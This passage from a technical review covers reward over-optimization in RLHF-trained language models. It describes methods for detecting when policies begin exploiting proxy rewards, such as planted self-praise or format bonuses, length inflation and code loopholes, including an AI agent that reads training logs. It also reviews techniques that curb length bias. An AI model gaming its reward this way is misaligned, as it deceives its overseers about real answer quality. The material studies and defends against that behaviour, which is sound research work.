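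Neither signal measures whether quality has stopped improving. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means only that 16% of answers earned the bonus. The cutoff of 0.99 makes the feature look more common than it is, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to pass. This rule can therefore place the onset before the clean score peaks.

The rule can also move the reported onset when behavior has not changed. On VerInstruct, the format feature reached 20% prevalence at steps 171, 171 and 169 with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, but the reported onsets were steps 316, 301 and 262. Fixed gap thresholds would explain this, because a gap of 0.08 requires the feature in 27% of answers with the smallest bonus and in 8% with the largest.

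Five of the researchers also labeled 120 answers without knowing which step each came from, and at least three agreed on each label. This shows that people can recognize the features consistently, but not that the onset dates are correct.

An ordinary run has no clean score, so a developer would have to use a gold score instead and already know which feature to count. If that feature is length, the developer would also need a cutoff, such as 400 words, because every answer has some length.

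### Reading the training log

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset without the clean score or the name of the feature. The agent received the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores from each step. It could read samples, run its own calculations and keep a list of hypotheses.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
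| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |

The errors add up to 120 steps, of which 82 come from the format run. The estimate for that run is still within its reference range, and all the estimates together fall outside their ranges by only 11 steps. Each log cost about five cents to analyze. General-purpose coding agents with the same data had total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

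Two simpler monitors examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and could not look further. Neither detected the decoupling in any of the three HealthBench runs. On the other three runs, the errors totaled 217 steps for the monitor without the proxy score and 300 for the one with it.

Success seems to depend on comparing different stages of training. In its successful searches, the agent sampled the whole run, identified a suspicious habit, found when it became common, and then examined that period closely. In one exploratory trial, a different model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the exploitation but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

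Answers that get longer during training can mislead this kind of search. One coding agent placed the start of decoupling in the HealthBench self-praise run at step 158, about 300 steps too early, and gave "length inflation" as the mechanism. That counts as an error because the planted bonus rewarded self-praise. But the clean judge may have its own length bias, so the agent could have found a real problem that the reference did not cover.

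All six runs contained exploitation, so this test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also leave obvious traces in the text, but harmful extra detail may not.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that uses the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

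$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt only}} - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\Delta$ is −0.30, the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as probable on average. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, $\Delta$ rises toward zero. The method outputs the checkpoint where $\Delta$ peaks. Evaluating each checkpoint requires 3,000 sampled answers but no outside judge.

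In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was 0.91 to 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence that $\Delta$ tracks the panel's score than the correlation is, since both quantities rise for much of each run. With the weak judges, $\Delta$ leveled off or reversed partway through training while the training judge's score kept rising.

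Policies of three sizes gave similar results in the weak-judge medical setting. $\Delta$ and the panel score peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, while for the 32-billion-parameter policy $\Delta$ peaked at step 325 and the panel score at step 400. Stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the maximum. Choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score gave a panel score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the maximum, so even perfect timing would have improved on that choice by less than two points in these runs.

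The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The researchers ruled this out for the weak-judge runs by having the panel grade those answers. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above the scores of answers written without the rubric. Growth in length doesn't explain the closing gap either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

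The method's main weakness is that it treats the rubric as the goal. In the strong-judge medical run, $\Delta$ kept rising until the last checkpoint, which suggests that training should continue. But by then the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model's answers.

### Distance from the starting model

Training often calculates KL divergence anyway, so a limit on it is the stopping rule that needs the least extra computation. But the right limit has to come from earlier gold scores, and the formulas from Gao and colleagues show that a better reward model can move the gold-score peak a long way. A tight restraint can also lower quality. In simulated runs in *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), raising the KL penalty above 0.001 significantly lowered the final gold score.

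The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats early-stopping indicators as a separate family of defenses, alongside changes to the reward. Miao and colleagues base their indicator on a reward model's internal representation of each answer.

Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck: training penalizes it for keeping information about an answer that doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. In the resulting representation, over-optimized answers tend to lie far from anything the starting model writes. To measure this, the researchers group the policy's answers into clusters and calculate the cluster separation index:

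$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i n_i d_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of answers in cluster $i$, and $d_i$ is the distance from the cluster's center to the nearest answer from the starting model. If all 100 answers are in one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 10. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 59. The stopping rule halts training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its previous changes, and reverts to the model from before that change.

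In one run against a standard reward model, the index rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. Similar jumps coincided with outliers on all 16 datasets the researchers tried. GPT-4 had labeled most of these outliers as over-optimized, for faults such as excessive caution or repetition.

The method requires training an InfoRM model, even if only to monitor a policy that learns from another reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation were not reliably over-optimized. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge some delay in detection. A more basic problem for length is that the rule responds to sudden changes. If answers drift away from the starting model's at a steady rate, each change is about as large as the average, so the rule never stops training.

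### Proxy points

A stopping point can also be a proxy score instead of a training step. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define a proxy point as the value of a reward above which further increases reduce true performance. To find one, they train a policy on that reward alone with no KL penalty, plot the evaluation score against the reward, and take the reward value where the evaluation score peaks.

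They did this with GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyday dialogue. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score was an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity. Over five runs per reward, the gold score rose and then fell as either reward increased.

The best reward values changed when the researchers considered both rewards together. They fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of the two rewards, and its highest point differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. That highest point was predicted from the fitted surface, and no individual run had reached it.

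Training can then aim for the proxy points instead of stopping at them. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. The weight on a reward rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls once it is above, which removes the incentive to raise the reward further.

Finding the points this way takes several complete runs with gold scores. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the points during a single run, using periodic gold evaluations. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the original procedure to a reward model based on a language model, repeated it several times, and used the most conservative result.

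The point of decoupling may carry over between runs better as a proxy score than as a step number, since one run can learn faster than another. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support, because their two optimization methods looked similar in plots of gold score against proxy score. The approach fails if the proxy score reaches its maximum while quality is still falling, as happened with most of the policies Liu and colleagues trained against judges that gave a score directly.

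### Forecasting the onset before training

In SimHack, Deng and colleagues try to predict the onset before a run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit a loophole. Their simulator tracks the probability that each training prompt gets a correct, exploiting or other answer, and learns from earlier runs how these probabilities change.

The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to forecast the median onset for eight new training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%, about half the error of estimating the onset from five real runs of each setup, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Four orderings of the training prompts chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

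All of these runs involved code, where a program can check whether each answer exploits a loophole, but there is no such test for extra detail in a medical answer.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in whether they need a gold score. Those that don't need one require fewer resources, but each depends on something else being right, such as the rubric or the reward model's representation. None of the published tests used a planted preference for length, so the methods' weaknesses for length are partly inferred from how the methods work.

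| Method | Inputs | Output | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gold peak | Gold scores for every checkpoint | Best checkpoint and interval | High | Flat peaks, biased gold judge |
| Slope reaching zero | Several gold-graded answers per prompt and checkpoint | Step at which extra length stops helping | Highest per checkpoint | Very uncertain if the slope changes slowly |
| CHERRL's rule (Wang and colleagues) | Proxy and clean scores, a known feature | Onset and range | A second score for every answer | Doesn't check whether quality has stalled |
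| Log-reading agent (Wang and colleagues) | Training log | Onset and suspected feature | About $0.05 per run | Unknown rate of false alarms |
| Self-internalization gap (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Rubrics, the policy's probabilities | Stopping checkpoint | 3,000 answers per checkpoint, no judge | Misses flaws in the rubric |
| KL limit | KL divergence, a limit from earlier runs | Stopping step | Almost none | The right limit varies between setups |
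| Cluster separation (Miao and colleagues) | An InfoRM reward model, test prompts | Alarm | Moderate | Misses gradual change |
| Proxy points (Moskovitz and colleagues) | Gold scores, usually from several runs | Target for the proxy score | High | Depends on the other rewards in use |
| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Earlier runs, a test for exploitation | Forecast of the onset | Low once the earlier runs exist | Tested only on code |

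## What remains of the gain when length is held in check

Repeating the training while keeping answers from growing directly tests how much of the improvement came from length. If the policy improves just as much, it didn't need longer answers to improve. Finding the point where extra length stops helping doesn't show how much length contributed before that point.

If the gain disappears, the result is harder to interpret. The extra words may have been useful, or restraining length may have disrupted learning. Both explanations fit the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, in which restraining length during PPO often kept the reward from rising.

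### Taking length out of the reward model

One approach is to correct the reward model before training the policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two output layers, or heads, on the same language model. The heads' scores, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, add up to a total that training fits to people's preferences. Training also minimizes

$$\left|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\right| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

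where $\rho$ is a correlation. This pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward 0 and the length head's toward 1. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still picked the longer answer in about 73% of the test pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model and 66% for people. The 73% follows from its agreement with people on 82.4% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and 45.4% of the rest. A likely reason it still favored longer answers is that the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, which can hide a preference among answers to the same prompt.

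The quality head was nonetheless the better training signal. Chen and colleagues trained many policies and compared those with similar average lengths. GPT-4 and a panel of eight college students both preferred the policies trained with the quality head to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Length can't explain this advantage, although the students' guidelines mentioned brevity.

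Post-hoc calibration corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length to a large set of scored answers, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. If 200-word answers average 1.0 and 400-word answers average 1.6, a 200-word answer that scores 1.4 is 0.4 above the curve, and a 400-word answer that scores 1.9 is 0.3 above it, so the shorter answer ranks higher after calibration.

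Choosing preference pairs for DPO with the original scores raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 23.9% to 41.8%, while choosing them with the corrected scores raised it to 51.4%. Average answer length rose from 1,967 characters to 2,404 with the original scores but fell to 1,867 with the corrected ones.

Subtracting the whole curve can remove credit for useful detail along with any bias, as length adjustments on leaderboards can. Huang and colleagues therefore include a setting that subtracts only part of it.

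In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then trained the reward model to fit people's preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The network's fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or dipped slightly, so a constant penalty per token would not match it.

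With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the corrected reward model picked the longer answer in about 57% of test pairs and the ordinary one in about 65%, while people picked it in 58%. After DPO with the corrected model's labels, the policy's raw win rate over its starting model was 67.3%, compared with 61.7% with the ordinary model's labels, even though its answers were 30% shorter. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preference for longer answers may be partly justified.

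To reduce length bias, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created counterfactual pairs of responses. Some pairs had similar content but different lengths, and others had similar lengths but different content. For the question about the swollen calf, the first kind might give the same advice in 150 and 300 words. The second might be two 150-word answers, only one of which mentions when to call an ambulance. They report that training a reward model on such pairs reduced its length bias and made the policy more concise.

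### GR³

A reward model without length bias is no help when answers grow for other reasons, so some methods act during reinforcement learning instead. The simplest subtracts a penalty for each token, but then the policy can raise its reward by writing less, however bad the answer is. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a penalty lowered task performance at every strength they tried. Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

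$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being short, and the incentive to be brief grows with the reward. Using the group's average allows longer answers to questions that need them. The researchers look for the largest $\alpha$ at which an average-length answer with the group's top reward would almost never get a negative advantage.

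The chat experiments used an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a reward of 0.9950 and a 2,000-token answer to the same prompt has 0.9955. Rescaling changes these to 0.9941 and 0.9937, so the shorter answer now scores higher. GRPO then magnifies the difference when it divides by the standard deviation. If the rewards had been 0.90 and 0.95, the longer answer would still have scored higher after rescaling, so the penalty matters mostly when answers are nearly tied.

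Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models against a Skywork reward model. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores below are not adjusted for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are.

| Policy | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
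| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With GR³, the larger model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 15.6 points while its answers grew by seven tokens. Ordinary GRPO gained 13.4 points and doubled the length of the answers, so the doubling was unnecessary for the gain. The result is more convincing because a judge that favors length would have helped ordinary GRPO.

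Length may still have contributed to the gain during training. Under GR³, answers first lengthened and later shortened, so the policy may have learned to include useful content in longer answers and then to express it in fewer words.

### QGLAS

GR³ changes the rewards before GRPO compares them, so an answer of above-average quality can get a negative advantage because it is long. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi et al., 2026) applied GR³ to stored answers and found that it reversed the sign of about 12% of advantages when rewards were graded, but only 0.3% when the same rewards were converted to pass or fail.

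Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda h_i$$

The term $h_i$ is zero unless the answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. In that case, it is twice the fraction by which the answer is shorter, capped at 1. The bonus therefore never rewards a bad answer for being short, and it can't change the sign of an advantage.

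The strength $\lambda$ depends on how much quality varies within the group:

$$\lambda = s\left[0.3 + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s}\right)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and $s_+$ is the range of rewards among the positive-advantage answers. (The ratio $s_+/s$ can't exceed 1.) Brevity therefore counts for more when the good answers are about equally good. Here is an invented group, with advantages measured as distance from the mean reward, as in Weng and colleagues' runs:

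| Answer | Words | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.80 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| B | 400 | 0.78 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| C | 300 | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| D | 500 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

B overtakes A because it is almost as good and a third shorter. C is the shortest but gets no bonus. If B's reward had been 0.65, the bonus would have been smaller and A would have stayed ahead.

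Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a Skywork reward model and tested it on two parts of Arena-Hard-v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They then recalculated the scores to adjust for length, and separately had a large Qwen3.5 model judge the same answers.

| Policy | Hard prompts: raw | Hard prompts: length-controlled | Hard prompts: second judge | Creative writing: raw | Creative writing: length-controlled | Creative writing: second judge |
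|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.6 | 15.0 | – | 16.5 | 18.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| GR³ | 17.1 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 56.4 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 60.4 |

QGLAS used about a third fewer tokens than ordinary training but scored close to it under both judges. After length control, the small differences between the two are within the margin of error.

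Adjusting for length removes little of ordinary training's gain in creative writing, where 27.3 of the 31.7 points remain, but most of it on hard prompts, where only 1.6 of 5.4 remain. The adjustment may also remove credit for useful content, so these figures could understate how much of the gain remains. QGLAS, which instead holds length down during training, kept 4.8 of the 5.4 raw points on hard prompts while using fewer tokens than the starting model. But these token counts include the model's reasoning, so its answers may have shrunk less than the totals did.

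### Whether the judges share the same tastes

A gain that remains without extra length may still come from something else that judges overrate, such as tidy headings or a confident tone. Because the second judge agrees with GPT-4.1, a quirk of GPT-4.1 is an unlikely explanation, but both judges could favor the same features as the Skywork reward model.

Weng and colleagues' other runs give some reason to suspect this. Ordinary training raised the creative writing score by 31.7 points with the Skywork model as the training judge, 12.3 points with a rubric-based judge and 7.0 points with a prompted judge. Training with Skywork may improve writing more, or Skywork's preferences may be closer to GPT-4.1's.

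IFBench is a useful check because it tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify. During ordinary training against Skywork, IFBench scores fell from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while both models' Arena-Hard scores rose. With QGLAS, the IFBench scores still ended at 26.0 and 39.0, so growth in length was probably not the main cause of the drop. With the rubric-based and prompted judges, Qwen3-4B's IFBench score rose to about 33.

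In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), statistically adjusting for length and markdown lowered the Arena-Hard win rates of policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points without changing their ranking. Without an adjusted score for the starting model, it isn't clear how much of the gain from training remains. The adjustment also can't remove the effect of any preference the judges share for features other than length and markdown.

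Blind human ratings of answers of equal length would be a better test, but the experiments with GR³ and QGLAS did not include any.

### Over-correction

A strong enough penalty removes useful detail. Weng and colleagues tried six strengths of each method and calculated how much of ordinary training's average gain over the starting model remained. "Length cut" is the reduction in tokens compared with ordinary training.

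| Strength | QGLAS: length cut | QGLAS: gain kept | GR³: length cut | GR³: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 13.8% | 111% | 17.3% | 94% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 110% | 22.9% | 83% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 102% | 32.9% | 76% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 91% | 37.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 81% | 43.2% | 61% |
| 6 (strongest) | 46.0% | 74% | 49.1% | 45% |

Creative writing accounts for about nine-tenths of the average gain, so the table provides little evidence about other tasks. On hard prompts, the policy trained with the strongest GR³ setting scored slightly lower than it did before training.

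The third row helps interpret experiments in which a length penalty removes the gain. Both methods cut length by about a third, but QGLAS kept the whole gain and GR³ lost a quarter of it. The loss under GR³ must therefore come from how the penalty interferes with learning, not from the shorter length alone. Reversed advantages seem to cause part of the loss. When Weng and colleagues set them to zero and trained again, GR³ kept 87% of the gain at about the same length. Singhal and colleagues' failed attempts to restrain length are therefore weak evidence that PPO needed longer answers.

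Li and colleagues' better results with GR³ do not necessarily contradict these. Their penalty kept length at or somewhat above its starting level, while the setting in the third row reduced it to about a quarter below that level. Weng and colleagues also used different training settings and were testing GR³ as a rival to their own method.

Reward models can over-correct too. The newer ones in *One Bias After Another* sometimes gave correct solutions lower scores for being verbose. A penalty can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments. For medical advice, average quality is a poor guide to how strong a penalty should be. Cutting fifty words of anatomy from the answer about the calf improves it, while cutting the sentence about breathlessness could be dangerous, yet the penalty rewards both cuts equally.

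### Rubric Dropout

Answers to a rubric often grow because the policy learns to satisfy the same criteria in every answer. Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, makes the criteria less predictable. At each training step, it removes a random subset of each prompt's rubric and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

This is the usual rubric reward, with weights $w_j$ and verdicts $c_j$, except that $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is kept for that step and 0 if it is dropped. All 16 answers to a prompt share the same subset of criteria, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

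Dropout makes an advantage that rests on one criterion less reliable than one that rests on several. Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting a single criterion worth three points, and another by meeting three criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in eight. A template that satisfies one generic criterion therefore earns credit less reliably. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

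The table shows how removing about half the criteria changed the gold score compared with ordinary training. The last column is the difference between each dropout run's peak and its average over steps 400–600.

| Field and model size | Change in peak | Change in late average | Remaining fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | +0.3 | +2.0 | 1.4 |
| Medicine, 4B | +0.9 | +3.0 | 2.6 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
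| Science, 8B | +2.3 | +7.0 | 12.4 |
| Science, 4B | +0.2 | +2.1 | 19.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | +2.0 | +3.4 | 14.5 |

Dropout reduces the late decline but does not prevent it. Its advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data. Removing about 60% of the criteria was too much in medicine, where the late average was 0.5 points below that of ordinary training. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

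Many rubrics contain two criteria that are nearly the same, which weakens the method. If each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. This variant improved the gold score further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

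Rubric Dropout does not target length, so its success doesn't show that length caused the decline. Some of its benefit in science may come from avoiding the length limit that cut off answers late in the ordinary run.

### Compared with stopping early

Stopping an ordinary run at its gold peak often works better than training longer with dropout. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, while the dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. In medicine, the ordinary run peaked at 31.2% and the dropout run averaged 30.1%. Stopping the dropout runs at their peaks gave 69.8% in science and 31.5% in medicine, only slightly better than the ordinary peaks. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't do enough gold grading to find the peak.

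Stopping early can also limit length, since answers are usually shorter at earlier checkpoints. A fair test of a length-control method would compare its final policy with the best checkpoint of an ordinary run, and with an ordinary checkpoint whose answers have the same average length. Li and colleagues and Weng and colleagues compared policies that had trained for equally long. This matters most for Li and colleagues' smaller model, whose length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell 6.2 points under ordinary GRPO. Not training at all would have avoided that loss, so part of GR³'s 10.2-point lead over ordinary GRPO reflects how long the ordinary run continued.
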